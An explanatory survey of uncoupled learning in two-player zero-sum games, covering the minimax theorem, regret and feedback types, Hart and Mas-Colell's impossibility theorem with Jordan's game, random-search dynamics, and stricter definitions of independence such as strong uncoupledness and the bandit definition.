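# Uncoupled learning in two-player zero-sum games: independence, convergence and rationality

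## Zero-sum games, repeated play and what players observe

In uncoupled learning in two-player zero-sum games, two players play the same game repeatedly, and each adjusts its play from its own experience without consulting the other. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is always the other's loss. Game theorists have known since 1928 what optimal play in such a game looks like. It is harder to determine whether two players who learn separately ever reach it, and the answer depends a good deal on what they observe as they play.

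### Matrix games and their value

A two-player zero-sum matrix game is a table of numbers. Player 1 picks a row, player 2 picks a column at the same moment, and the number in that cell is what player 1 receives and player 2 pays. Players may also randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions. If A is the table, x is player 1's mixed strategy and y is player 2's, then player 1's expected payoff is

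u(x, y) = the sum, over all rows i and columns j, of xᵢ Aᵢⱼ yⱼ.

Player 1 wants this number large and player 2 wants it small.

Suppose player 1 must announce x before player 2 chooses. Player 2 will then pick whichever y makes u(x, y) smallest, so the most that player 1 can secure is

max over x of [ min over y of u(x, y) ].

If player 2 has to announce first, player 1 gets

min over y of [ max over x of u(x, y) ].

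Player 1 does at least as well when player 2 chooses first, because choosing last cannot hurt. In 1928 John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, which states that in every matrix game where players can randomise, the best expected payoff player 1 can guarantee is the same whoever chooses first. This payoff is called the value of the game.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. In a zero-sum game, player 1's equilibrium strategy guarantees it at least the value whatever player 2 does, and player 2's equilibrium strategy holds player 1 to at most the value. Such a game may have several equilibria, but each player's payoff is the same in all of them.

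Most pairs of strategies are not equilibria, and a theory of learning needs a measure of how far off they are. The usual one is the duality gap:

gap(x, y) = max over x′ of u(x′, y) − min over y′ of u(x, y′).

The first term is player 1's payoff from a best response to y, a strategy that does as well as possible against y. The second is player 1's payoff from x when player 2 plays a best response to x. The difference is the sum of what each player could gain by deviating alone, so it is zero exactly at equilibrium. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) call this difference the exploitability gap in *The Harder Path*.

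### Matching pennies

Matching pennies is the standard small example. Each player shows one side of a coin, and player 1 wins a penny if the sides match and loses one if they differ.

| | Player 2 shows heads | Player 2 shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 shows heads | 1 | −1 |
| Player 1 shows tails | −1 | 1 |

Suppose player 1 shows heads with probability 1/2 + a and player 2 with probability 1/2 + b, where a and b lie between −1/2 and 1/2 and measure each strategy's deviation from a fair coin. The coins match with probability (1/2 + a)(1/2 + b) + (1/2 − a)(1/2 − b) = 1/2 + 2ab and differ with probability 1/2 − 2ab, so player 1's expected payoff is 4ab.

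The only equilibrium is a = b = 0, and the value of the game is 0. The equilibrium is completely mixed, since both players use both actions. When b = 0, player 1 earns 4a × 0 = 0 whatever a is, so its own payoff gives it no incentive to play its two actions with equal probability. The reason to choose a = 0 is that player 2 can exploit any other choice.

At a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, a point away from equilibrium, player 1 shows heads 70% of the time, player 2 shows heads 60% of the time, and player 1 earns 4 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.08 pennies per round. Player 1's best response is to show heads always (a = 1/2), which would earn it 0.2, a gain of 0.12. Player 2's best response is to show tails always (b = −1/2), which would lower player 1's payoff to −0.4, a gain for player 2 of 0.48. The duality gap is the sum of these gains, 0.12 + 0.48 = 0.6. The same calculation gives a gap of 2|a| + 2|b| at any point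 (a, b).

### Repeated play and regret

Anyone who knows the table can find an equilibrium strategy by linear programming, a standard method of optimisation, and play it forever. In *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, Freund and Schapire (1996) give three reasons why that may not be good enough: the player may not know the table, the table may be too large for the computation, or the opponent may be weaker than the theory assumes. Against a weaker opponent, an equilibrium strategy misses easy winnings. For example, a player who tosses a fair coin earns nothing, on average, from someone who shows heads every time, but would earn a penny a round by always showing heads.

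These problems have no remedy in a single round, but they can have one in repeated play. In each round t, the players choose mixed strategies xₜ and yₜ, draw actions from them, observe something about the outcome and adjust. In self-play, both players run the same learning rule against each other. In *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) credit self-play methods with producing superhuman programs for Go, poker, Stratego and Diplomacy.

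The usual yardstick for a single learner is regret. After T rounds, player 1's regret is

max over x of [ u(x, y₁) + … + u(x, y_T) ] − [ u(x₁, y₁) + … + u(x_T, y_T) ],

that is, what the best fixed strategy would have earned in hindsight, minus what the player earned. Say player 2 showed heads in 60 rounds of matching pennies out of 100. Showing heads throughout would have earned player 1 60 − 40 = 20 pennies. If it earned 5, its regret is 15, or 0.15 per round. A no-regret rule is one whose average regret per round shrinks to zero (or below) as play goes on, whatever the opponent does.

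Such rules exist and can be very simple. Freund and Schapire analyse a version of what most later writers call multiplicative weights. The learner keeps a weight for every action and plays each action with probability proportional to its weight. After each round it multiplies every weight by a factor that is smaller the worse that action would have done. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, there are n actions, and the learner tunes the factor to a known number of rounds T, the average regret is at most √(2 ln n / T) + (ln n)/T. This bound is about 0.012 for two actions and 10,000 rounds.

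Freund and Schapire use this bound to prove the minimax theorem. Suppose player 1 runs the rule, and player 2 sees each xₜ before choosing the reply that lowers player 1's payoff most. Let m be player 1's average payoff over the run and ε its average regret. No fixed strategy of player 2 would have left player 1 with less than m, so the average of player 1's strategies secures at least m against any strategy. Since player 1's average regret is ε, no fixed strategy would have earned it more than m + ε against the average of player 2's strategies, so player 2 can hold player 1 to m + ε by announcing that average. The order in which the players announce their strategies therefore changes the payoff player 1 can secure by at most ε, and a longer run makes ε as small as one likes.

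*Matrix games with bandit feedback* (O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband, 2020) measures regret by comparing the learner's earnings with the value of the game, instead of the usual comparison with the best fixed strategy. In matching pennies against an opponent who always shows heads, a player who chooses by flipping a fair coin has zero regret on average by this measure, but its usual regret grows by an average of a penny every round.

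The usual definition of regret measures how much better a player could have done against the opponent's actual choices, but it does not account for how a learning opponent would have reacted to different play. This omission matters throughout self-play. The payoff table never changes, but Soleymani and Piliouras (2026) point out in *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* that each player's payoffs shift whenever the other player adjusts, and that those shifts feed into the next adjustment.

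### What a player sees after one round

Suppose the players are again at the point a = 0.2, b = 0.1, and player 1's coin comes up heads and player 2's tails. Player 1 loses a penny. The kind of feedback determines what else it finds out.

Under gradient feedback, a player sees the expected payoff of each of its actions against the opponent's current mixed strategy. Player 1 sees 0.2 for heads and −0.2 for tails, and player 2 sees −0.4 for heads and 0.4 for tails. These numbers do not depend on which actions the players happen to draw. They are called a gradient because they are the slopes of a player's expected payoff with respect to its own probabilities. Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Kim, in *Near-Optimal No-Regret Algorithms for Zero-Sum Games*, use this kind of feedback, but their players know neither the payoff table nor how many actions the opponent has. In matching pennies, a player who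 knows the rules can work out the opponent's strategy from the feedback, since player 1's expected payoff from heads is exactly 2b. Muthukumar, Phade and Sahai (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with Optimal No-Regret Learning*, call strategies "telepathic" when they rely on seeing the opponent's exact probabilities, and argue that in an ordinary repeated game players see only each other's actions.

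In that more ordinary case, player 1 sees that player 2 showed tails. If it knows the table, it also knows that tails would have won. It does not see that player 2 shows heads 60% of the time, and it can infer very little about that from one round. Even if player 2 kept that probability fixed, the observed share of heads after 100 rounds would typically be off by about five percentage points.

Seeing the opponent's actions helps a player even more when the player does not know the payoff table. In *Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (2025), both players see each other's actions and a noisy payoff, and the algorithm keeps a running average of the payoff for each pair of actions. With enough plays of every pair, these averages approximate the table. Fiegel and colleagues note that the players can then compute an equilibrium of the estimated game and play it.

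Bandit feedback rules out this approach. Player 1 sees only that it showed heads and received −1. The term comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, where a gambler learns only about the machine just played. Someone who knew the rules of matching pennies could infer from the −1 that player 2 had shown tails, but in the bandit setting players do not know the payoff table, and the payoffs are usually noisy as well. In a noisy version of the game, player 1 might win a prize with probability 2/3 when the coins match and 1/3 when they differ. A missing prize is only weak evidence about what player 2 did, even for a player who knows these odds. Fiegel and colleagues build their hard cases from small variations on this game.

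Papers use the term "bandit feedback" in different ways. O'Donoghue and colleagues, like the 2025 paper with the similar title, use it even though their players see each other's actions. The narrower meaning, in which players see only their own payoffs, is the one that matters for independent learning, because players then can't reconstruct the payoff table cell by cell.

### Three demands on a learning rule

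A learning rule is uncoupled if a player's updates do not depend on the other player's payoff function. It is convergent if, in self-play, the players' current strategies approach a Nash equilibrium. It is rational if the player's strategy approaches a best response whenever the opponent's strategy converges.

Bowling and Veloso (2001) introduced rationality and convergence as a pair of criteria in *Rational and Convergent Learning in Stochastic Games*, which studies games that move between states. They found that none of the existing learning algorithms they examined met both criteria, and proposed a new one based on the principle "learn quickly while losing, slowly while winning". They proved that it is rational, but had only experimental evidence that it converges.

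Uncoupledness comes from economics. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, defend it as a natural limit on information, because players can observe what others do much more easily than why they do it. Cai, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, set out all three demands together. Their version of uncoupledness is stricter and also bars players from seeing each other's actions or exchanging messages.

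The best argument for wanting all three properties is an example from Wei, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Last-iterate Convergence of Decentralized Optimistic Gradient Descent/Ascent…*. In a market, nobody can force traders to follow a particular learning rule, but somebody can recommend one. If every trader follows it, convergence brings the market to equilibrium. If some traders play a fixed strategy instead, rationality means that those who followed the recommendation still respond as well as they can, so they have less reason to regret it. Uncoupledness lets each trader run the rule alone, without a central controller that collects everyone's actions and payoffs and decides for all of them. In a large game, or among rivals, such a controller may not exist. Cai and colleagues (2023) add that if each player can run an ordinary single-player learning algorithm, designers can build a system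 of many learners from parts they already have.

Matching pennies shows that a learning rule can easily meet one of the two demands, convergence or rationality, without meeting the other. Two players who toss fair coins forever are at equilibrium from the first round, but neither would exploit an opponent who always shows heads. A rule that always plays a best response to the opponent's previous strategy is optimal against that opponent, but it cycles in self-play. If both players start on heads, player 2 switches to tails, player 1 follows, player 2 switches back to heads, and player 1 follows again, which returns them to their starting point after four rounds.

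## Uncoupled dynamics and the theorem that none always reaches equilibrium

Tossing a fair coin works in matching pennies, but a learning rule has to work across a whole family of games. A rule is uncoupled if a player in a given position would adjust in the same way even if the opponent's payoffs changed, as long as the player's own payoffs did not. Hart and Mas-Colell made this idea precise in 2003 and proved that, in general games, no smooth uncoupled rule always leads to equilibrium. Their theorem does not apply to zero-sum games, more because of how uncoupledness is defined than because of how learning works.

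### The definition and the theorem

In the 2003 model there can be any number of players, and time runs continuously. Write x for the list of all players' current strategies and uᵢ for player i's payoff function. A dynamic is uncoupled if, for every player i,

rate of change of player i's strategy = Fᵢ(x; uᵢ).

A player's movement may depend on what everyone is currently playing and on its own entire payoff function, but not on anyone else's payoff function. So a player with the same payoff function in two games moves the same way from the same point in both.

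This definition does not require a player to move in a direction that raises its payoff. Hart and Mas-Colell therefore show that the limit on information is enough to prevent the dynamics from always reaching equilibrium. Earlier impossibility results covered rules that do require payoff-raising moves, such as best-reply dynamics, so those failures could have been due to the players' short-sighted pursuit of payoff.

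The problem is trivial if the dynamics can be coupled. In a game with a single equilibrium x*, let the strategy profile x change at the rate x* − x. It then converges to x* in a straight line from any starting point. But this rule is coupled, because finding x* generally requires knowing every player's payoffs.

The theorem concerns families in which every game has exactly one equilibrium, the case where convergence should be easiest. Hart and Mas-Colell require the dynamic to be continuously differentiable and to reach the equilibrium from every starting point. They also require small displacements from equilibrium to die out exponentially. They state this last condition using the Jacobian, a table whose entry in row i and column j measures how much player i's rate of change responds to a small shift in player j's strategy. Small displacements shrink if every eigenvalue of the Jacobian has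 a negative real part and can grow if any has a positive one. Hart and Mas-Colell require all the real parts to be negative, which excludes dynamics that converge more slowly than exponentially.

They then present a game for which no uncoupled dynamic meets these conditions on any family containing that game and all games whose payoffs are close to its own, however small the allowed difference.

### The proof for Jordan's game

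The clearest case is a game that James Jordan introduced in 1993. Three players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1, and each earns 1 for succeeding and 0 for failing. At least two players always show the same side, so one of them wants to switch. The only equilibrium is for each player to show heads with probability 1/2.

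Now vary the payoffs slightly. Player i still earns 1 for showing tails against heads, but it earns aᵢ, a number close to 1, for showing heads against tails. Let x₁ be the probability that player 1 shows heads. Player 3 is indifferent between its two sides when a₃(1 − x₁) = x₁, which gives

x₁ = a₃ / (1 + a₃).

Player 1's equilibrium strategy therefore depends on player 3's payoffs and not at all on its own. The proof turns on this fact.

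Suppose an uncoupled dynamic satisfied the theorem's conditions, and that player 1 is at x₁ = 0.52 while the other two players are at 1/2. This point is not an equilibrium of Jordan's original game, but it is an equilibrium of the modified game with a₃ = 0.52/0.48 ≈ 1.083 and a₁ = a₂ = 1. The dynamic must stay still at equilibrium, so player 1 does not move in the modified game. Player 1's payoffs are the same in both games, so player 1 does not move from this point in Jordan's game either.

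The same argument works for any x₁ near 1/2, with a₃ = x₁/(1 − x₁). So in Jordan's game, player 1's strategy has zero rate of change whenever the other two play 1/2 and x₁ is near 1/2. The derivative of that rate with respect to x₁, which is the first diagonal entry of the Jacobian, is therefore zero. By symmetry, the other two diagonal entries are also zero.

The sum of the diagonal entries, called the trace, equals the sum of the eigenvalues. Since the trace is zero, the eigenvalues' real parts cannot all be negative. They cannot all be zero either, because a three-by-three table of real numbers has at least one real eigenvalue, which would then be zero, and the theorem's conditions rule out a zero eigenvalue. So some eigenvalue has a positive real part, and small displacements in some direction grow, moving the dynamic away from the equilibrium it was supposed to reach.

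Uncoupledness constrains player 1 more than the proof needs. Adjusting a₂ as well as a₃ shows that player 1's strategy does not change when player 2 plays 1/2, for any nearby strategies of players 1 and 3. At most three entries of the Jacobian are then nonzero, and every eigenvalue λ satisfies λ³ = k, where k is the product of those entries. Unless k is zero, the three solutions are evenly spaced on a circle around zero, so at least one has a positive real part, which makes the equilibrium unstable.

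Hart and Mas-Colell also prove the theorem with two players instead of a ring of three. Each player picks a point in a disc of radius 1 and wants to be as close as possible to a target, which depends on the other player's point. When the other player's point is near the centre, the target lies in the same direction but twice as far out. When that point is farther from the centre, the target also turns by up to 45 degrees, so the only equilibrium has both players at the centre.

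Player 1 can't tell from its own payoffs whether player 2 is in a different game, where player 2's current point is its best choice whatever player 1 does. In that game player 1 would have to settle on its target, so an uncoupled rule must pull it there in the original game too. When both players are near the centre and about equally far from it, each is pulled towards a point twice as far from the centre as the other player is. This only suggests that they move outwards, since the motion has four dimensions, but the Jacobian again has an eigenvalue with a positive real part.

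### Searching at random

These proofs apply to deterministic rules whose only inputs are the player's own payoff function and the current strategies. Players who can randomise could use a cruder method, playing at random until they reach an equilibrium and then staying there. But no player can recognise an equilibrium alone, because each can check only whether its own strategy is a best response.

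In *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2006) worked out how much memory the players need for such a search. Play now proceeds in rounds, and each player sees everyone's actions and knows its own payoff function. Hart and Mas-Colell first look at pure equilibria, in which nobody randomises.

Even with random moves, players who remember only the last round cannot always reach a pure equilibrium. A player whose last action was a best reply has to repeat it, because the opponent's payoffs might make the current pair of actions the only equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell construct a game with three actions per player where this rule keeps the players from ever reaching the only pure equilibrium, unless they start there. The example depends on ties between best replies. Without such ties, one round of memory is enough to reach a pure equilibrium in any two-player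 game that has one.

If players remember the last two rounds, a simple rule leads them to a pure equilibrium in every game that has one, for any number of players. Each player repeats their action if nobody's action changed between those two rounds and their own was a best reply to the others. Otherwise, they pick an action uniformly at random. Once the players happen to play the same equilibrium twice in a row, nobody changes action again. From any other position, there is some chance of doing this within three rounds, so with probability 1 they eventually do.

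However, the search can take a long time. If two players have ten actions each and the game has one pure equilibrium, a random round hits it with probability 1/100. The players must hit it twice in a row, which takes roughly 10,000 rounds on average.

The kind of memory matters more in games with no pure equilibrium, such as matching pennies. For these games, Hart and Mas-Colell aim for an ε-equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone. If players recall a fixed number R of recent rounds, an uncoupled rule can make the long-run frequencies of their actions converge to an ε-equilibrium with probability 1. However, no such rule can guarantee that their current mixed strategies also converge to one with probability 1.

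To see why, give player 1 its matching-pennies payoffs, so it wants to match player 2. In one game, player 2 wants to differ, and player 1 should play heads with probability close to one half. In another, player 2 prefers heads whatever player 1 does, and player 1 should play heads nearly always. In both games, runs of R rounds in which both players show heads will keep occurring by chance. After such a run, player 1 has the same payoffs and remembers the same history in both games, so it must play the same way in both, which is wrong in at least one of them.

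A player who can remember something indefinitely avoids this problem. Hart and Mas-Colell give their players a finite memory that need not consist of the latest rounds. The players act at random until a block of rounds repeats. Each player then treats the frequencies in the block as mixed strategies and checks whether its own strategy is close to a best reply to the others'. Anyone who fails the check deliberately breaks the pattern. If the pattern continues for another round, everyone has passed, and the players store the block and play its frequencies from then on. Their current strategies converge to an ε-equilibrium with probability 1. The rule is still uncoupled, but it is an exhaustive search with a good stopping test and hardly resembles gradual improvement.

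### Searching without seeing the opponent

The players in *Regret testing* (Foster and Young, 2006) also search at random, but they need not know that they have an opponent. Each player keeps a mixed strategy for a period of many rounds. In most rounds it draws its action from that strategy, but occasionally it picks an action uniformly at random instead. At the end of the period, it compares the average payoff of each action in the uniformly random rounds with its average payoff in the other rounds. If some action did better by more than a set tolerance, the player picks a new mixed strategy at random, and every mixed strategy has some chance of selection. Otherwise it keeps the old one.

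For any two-player game and any ε, Foster and Young prove that, with suitable settings, the players' behaviour is an ε-equilibrium with probability at least 1 − ε at every sufficiently late round. This is weaker than convergence, because an unlucky day of sampling can still make a player abandon an equilibrium. The proof shows that the players return to equilibrium much faster than they leave it. If they tighten the settings slowly enough, their behaviour converges in probability to the set of equilibria, meaning that the chance of being far from that set at a given round shrinks to zero as play continues. Germano and Lugosi modified the procedure so that the strategies converge with probability 1.

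The settings used in the proof make learning far too slow for practical use. With two actions per player, payoffs between 0 and 1, and ε = 0.1, Foster and Young's sufficient bounds give a single day of about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ rounds. Shorter days may well be enough, but their theorem does not cover them.

*Completely uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibria* (Babichenko, 2012) studies players who know only their own available actions and their own past actions and payoffs. There is no rule for such players that leads with probability 1 to pure equilibria in almost all games that have them, but there is one that leads with probability 1 to ε-equilibria. An earlier working paper by Babichenko with the same title proves a version of the impossibility for players with finite memory, even if the share of rounds spent at a pure equilibrium only has to tend to 1.

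Players using the two-round rule can do what Babichenko's players cannot because each knows its own payoff function and sees its opponents' actions, so it can check whether its action is a best reply. Players without that information have to try their other actions to find out. As Hart and Mas-Colell observed in 2006, they would apparently have to keep experimenting even at an equilibrium, and every experiment disturbs it.

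### Adding variables without adding chance

Uncoupled dynamics can also get around the 2003 theorem without randomness. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Toonsi and Shamma, 2023) keeps smooth, deterministic motion in continuous time but drops the condition that a player carries forward only its current strategy. Players also keep auxiliary variables, such as a running record of past payoffs.

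One such rule works by anticipation. Let p be the list of expected payoffs of a player's actions at this moment, and let z be a smoothed record of p that changes at the rate λ(p − z). When λ is large, λ(p − z) is close to the speed at which p is changing, so

p + γλ(p − z)

is a forecast of the payoffs a time γ ahead. The player then shifts towards the actions that do well in the forecast. It uses no information about the opponent's payoff function, and it does not even need to know its own, because it simply reacts to p.

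The zero-trace argument no longer holds when rules have auxiliary variables. The diagonal entries for the players' strategies may still be zero, but each auxiliary variable adds a diagonal entry that can be negative. Toonsi and Shamma prove that for every isolated, completely mixed equilibrium in the games they study, some uncoupled rule of this kind converges to it from nearby starting points. In a simulation of Jordan's game, play converged with only player 1 using a rule resembling anticipation, while the other two followed ordinary gradient play, which moves a strategy in the direction of its current payoffs. A rule that converges also does so when the payoffs change slightly, the situation where the contradiction in the 2003 proof arises.

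But the rule depends on the game. Toonsi and Shamma prove that any linear rule of this type that is stable in Jordan's game can be made unstable by multiplying player 1's payoffs by some constant, even though this changes neither the players' incentives nor the equilibrium. So no single rule in this class works for all such equilibria. Each equilibrium has some rule that works, but the existence proof gives the players no guidance on finding it.

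Toonsi and Shamma (2026), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, extend the local convergence result to finite games, still for isolated, completely mixed equilibria that meet a regularity condition. They also find a sharper obstacle that does not depend on the rules being linear. It comes from two four-player games that use the same payoff tables but match the players differently. In one, each player's payoff depends on the next player around a ring; in the other, players 1 and 4 face each other, as do players 2 and 3. Under the paper's assumptions, both games have the same equilibrium strategies. The two Jacobians contain the same blocks in a different order, which gives their determinants opposite signs. Stability in both games would require the signs to agree, so no rule in a very broad class can be exponentially stable in both.

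A learning rule that reaches an equilibrium this way can also fail to be rational. In a coordination game, two players each earn 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise, and one equilibrium has both choosing at random with equal probability. Toonsi and Shamma make play converge to that equilibrium from nearby, but this requires auxiliary variables that are unstable on their own. In their example, when they then hold player 1's payoffs fixed at 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, player 1 ends up always choosing the second, which is the worse action.

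That trade-off is not necessary in two-player zero-sum games. Toonsi and Shamma show that, for any isolated, completely mixed equilibrium of such a game, gradient play with internally stable auxiliary variables can converge to the equilibrium from nearby. If the underlying rule tends toward a best response once payoffs settle, internal stability also preserves that tendency. For players who see only the payoffs they receive, the paper's version guarantees convergence to the equilibrium only with positive probability, which may be well below 1.

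### Why zero-sum games escape the 2003 theorem

Near the end of the 2003 paper, Hart and Mas-Colell note that some uncoupled dynamics do converge in special families of games, including two-player zero-sum games. They add in a footnote that knowing a game belongs to such a family can reveal the other player's payoffs. In a zero-sum game, each player can infer the other's payoffs from their own, since u₂ = −u₁.

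The paper goes no further, but its point implies that the 2003 definition rules out no dynamics in two-player zero-sum games. The definition lets player i's movement depend on uᵢ in any way, and in these games uᵢ determines the other player's payoff function. A player can therefore do anything with its own payoff function that it could do with both.

Under the coupled rule from earlier, strategies change at the rate x* − x. In a zero-sum game, each player can work out an equilibrium strategy from its own payoff table and move toward it. In matching pennies, the deviations a and b from a fair coin then change at rates −a and −b, so both shrink by about 63% in each unit of time. The Jacobian's eigenvalues are both −1, so the rule passes even the strict stability test. If the game has several equilibria, the players do not have to agree on one, because any equilibrium strategy of player 1 forms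 an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of player 2.

The proof for Jordan's game does not work for two-player zero-sum games. It requires changing one player's payoffs in a way that changes another player's equilibrium strategy but leaves that other player's payoffs fixed. This is impossible in a two-player zero-sum game, where changing one player's payoffs always changes the other's. The argument does apply to matching pennies once the family also includes nearby games that are not zero-sum. Player 2's payoffs can then vary independently, so both diagonal entries of the Jacobian are zero and its two eigenvalues cannot both have negative real parts.

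So the theorem leaves open whether players in a zero-sum game can reach equilibrium by learning. The rule x* − x satisfies the 2003 definition, but it involves no learning and is not rational. Ordinary learning rules can still cycle in zero-sum games, though the theorem doesn't imply that they must. A definition of independence constrains players in these games only if it restricts something other than the use of the opponent's payoff function, such as a player's knowledge of its own payoff table or its ability to observe the opponent's actions.

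## Stricter definitions of independence, and hidden coordination

The 2003 definition leaves a gap in zero-sum games, which Daskalakis and colleagues closed in 2011 by hiding the payoff table from the players. They called this stricter condition strong uncoupledness.

### Strong uncoupledness

Under this definition, a player initially knows its own actions, but not even how many actions the opponent has. Each round, gradient feedback gives it the expected payoff of each of its actions.

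Hiding the table is not enough, because players can recover it. If player 2 plays column 1 for certain in round 1, column 2 in round 2 and so on, player 1's feedback reveals the table one column at a time. Player 1 can play its rows in order during the same rounds, so that player 2 sees the table row by row. With ten actions each, both players know the whole table after ten rounds, and each can compute an equilibrium strategy and play it forever. Daskalakis and colleagues note that this works even if neither player knows how many actions the other has. In that case, the players alternate between recovering pieces of the table and solving those pieces until they detect an exact equilibrium.

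The definition therefore limits memory. Between rounds, a player may keep a constant number of payoff lists, a constant number of mixed strategies, running totals of either, and a few counters such as the round number. Multiplicative weights stays well within this limit because it needs only the last strategy and the newest payoffs. A player who can store five payoff lists cannot store a table with a thousand columns but can store the full table for matching pennies, so the limit only matters in larger games.

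Players could get around a memory limit of this kind because the model allows exact arithmetic with real numbers, which have unlimited digits. A player could store every round's payoffs in the digits of a single number. Daskalakis and colleagues exclude this as "funny bit arithmetic" and require each round's computation to take polynomial time. They do not formally define cheating or claim to prove that it is impossible in their model. They say only that their own method does not cheat and that they know of no obvious method that would.

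Their players both know the same upper bound on the size of the payoffs, and both know which of them is the row player. Daskalakis and colleagues suggest that the players could settle the roles by choosing strategies at random until a round has a nonzero payoff. Whoever gained in that round would become the row player.

Later papers have used the term "strongly uncoupled" more loosely, though Rakhlin and Sridharan (2013), in *Optimization, Learning, and Games with Predictable Sequences*, keep the memory limit. Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues (2022), in *Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with O(log T) Swap Regret in Multiplayer Games*, emphasise that players have no information about the game and decide only from the payoffs they receive. Tsuchiya (2025), in *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge*, requires a player's strategy to depend only on the payoff lists from earlier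 rounds, but doesn't limit how many the player stores. Taken literally, this definition lets players recover the table column by column. This doesn't affect Tsuchiya's results, which concern one simple algorithm, but proving that a method is strongly uncoupled in this sense establishes less than it would under the 2011 definition.

### The bandit definition

In the definition used by Cai and colleagues (2023), each player's actions come from a standalone procedure whose only inputs are the player's own payoff and, in games with states, the current state. Players can't exchange messages or share random numbers, but they may remember and compute as much as they like.

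| | Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) | Strong uncoupledness (2011) | Bandit definition (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows at the start | Its own payoff function | Its own actions, its role and a bound on payoffs | Its own actions and the range of payoffs |
| Sees each round | Everyone's current strategies | The expected payoff of each of its actions | Its own action and payoff, and any state |
| Stores | Nothing beyond current strategies | A constant number of payoff lists, strategies and counters | No limit |
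| Shares | No rule | No rule on shared random numbers | No messages or shared random numbers |

The missing memory limit matters less than one might expect, even though players with bandit feedback can recover the payoff table. In noisy matching pennies, for example, player 1 has a 2/3 chance of a prize if the actions match and a 1/3 chance if they don't. The players could agree beforehand to spend 1,000 rounds on each of the four pairs of actions, in a fixed order. Each player sees only its own payoffs, but knows from the schedule which pair of actions produced them. After 4,000 rounds, both know every entry to within about 1.5 percentage points and can compute a near-equilibrium. They do this without seeing each other's actions, sending messages or using shared random numbers.

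This plan fails the convergence requirement. Since 4,000 rounds give only an approximate table, the players would have to return to the timetable repeatedly to approach an exact equilibrium. Each time, they would play single actions with certainty, which in this game is as far from equilibrium as they can get.

### Agreements made before play

Players who run the same rule have agreed at least on that rule. The mildest case is a shared step size, the number that sets how far a strategy moves after each round. In the matrix-game algorithm of Cai and colleagues (2023), both players use a step size of t^(−5/8) in round t, or 1/32 in round 256. Each player computes it from its own count of rounds. Both definitions allow this, and strong uncoupledness explicitly lets a player store the round number.

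A schedule like this is the same for every game. Settings that depend on the particular game are more doubtful, because they give players information that they were supposed to learn. Cai and colleagues (2023) object that the 2021 algorithm of Wei and colleagues for games with states requires players to coordinate their updates and to know certain facts about the game in advance, such as how long it can take to return to a state. The algorithm still meets Cai and colleagues' definition, and they mark it as uncoupled in their comparison table, but with an asterisk.

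Both definitions also allow deliberately unequal learning rates. One player adjusts slowly and the other quickly, so the fast player faces an opponent whose strategy barely changes. Cai and colleagues (2023) count an algorithm of this kind as uncoupled, although its convergence proof covers only one player's strategy. Neither player needs information about the other's progress. Someone must decide which player is slow, but this is easy if the players have fixed roles, as in the 2011 model.

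Strong uncoupledness forbids learning rates that depend on the opponent's number of actions. Tsuchiya studies such rates for optimistic Hedge, a form of multiplicative weights that counts the latest payoffs twice, and finds the ones that give the best bound on the sum of the two players' regrets. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, player 1 has two actions and player 2 has a million, the rates are about 0.13 for player 1 and 1.95 for player 2. The bound on the total regret is then 14.4, compared with 30.0 when the players don't know each other's number of actions. To allow this knowledge, Tsuchiya defines an intermediate class, "cardinality-aware" strongly uncoupled dynamics. The bandit definition does not specify whether players may know this number, and Cai and colleagues (2023) assume for simplicity that both players have the same actions.

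The method of Cai and colleagues (2025) needs closer agreement between the players. Each player runs a learning algorithm but plays the running average of the strategies it produces. Suppose player 2's algorithm in matching pennies produces b = 0.1 and then b = 0.3, where b is the deviation from a fair coin. Player 2 plays 0.1 and then the average, 0.2. Heads earns player 1 an expected 2b, so player 1 sees 0.2 and then 0.4. Player 1 then computes 2 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.6, which is what heads would earn against b = 0.3, a strategy player 2 has computed but not played. If player 2 had chosen 0.1 and then 0.2 without averaging, the 0.6 would be the payoff against a strategy that player 2's algorithm never produced.

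With bandit feedback, the players have to estimate these payoffs, so they hold their strategies fixed for blocks of rounds. Block t lasts d × log(1/δ) × t⁴ rounds, where d is the larger of the two action counts and δ controls the chance of failure. For d = 2 and δ = 0.01, the first three blocks last about 9, 147 and 746 rounds, and the tenth lasts about 92,000. Both players must change strategy in the same round. A player who started late would average over two of the opponent's strategies, and the subtraction in block t multiplies any error in that block's average by t. The bandit definition allows synchronised blocks because each player can find the boundaries by counting rounds. Strong uncoupledness also permits counting, but the player with fewer actions could not know d, which is the opponent's action count.

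### Coordination during play

In some algorithms, players tell each other the entropy of their policies, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability. A fair coin has entropy 0.693, and a coin that shows one side 70% of the time has entropy 0.611. In matching pennies, a player who is told that the opponent's entropy is 0.611 knows that the opponent plays one side 70% of the time, but not which side. Both definitions exclude this exchange. Cai and colleagues (2023) call a 2021 algorithm coupled because it relied on the exchange, and they show that the exchange is unnecessary. Their own algorithm also uses entropy, but each player uses only the entropy of their own policy.

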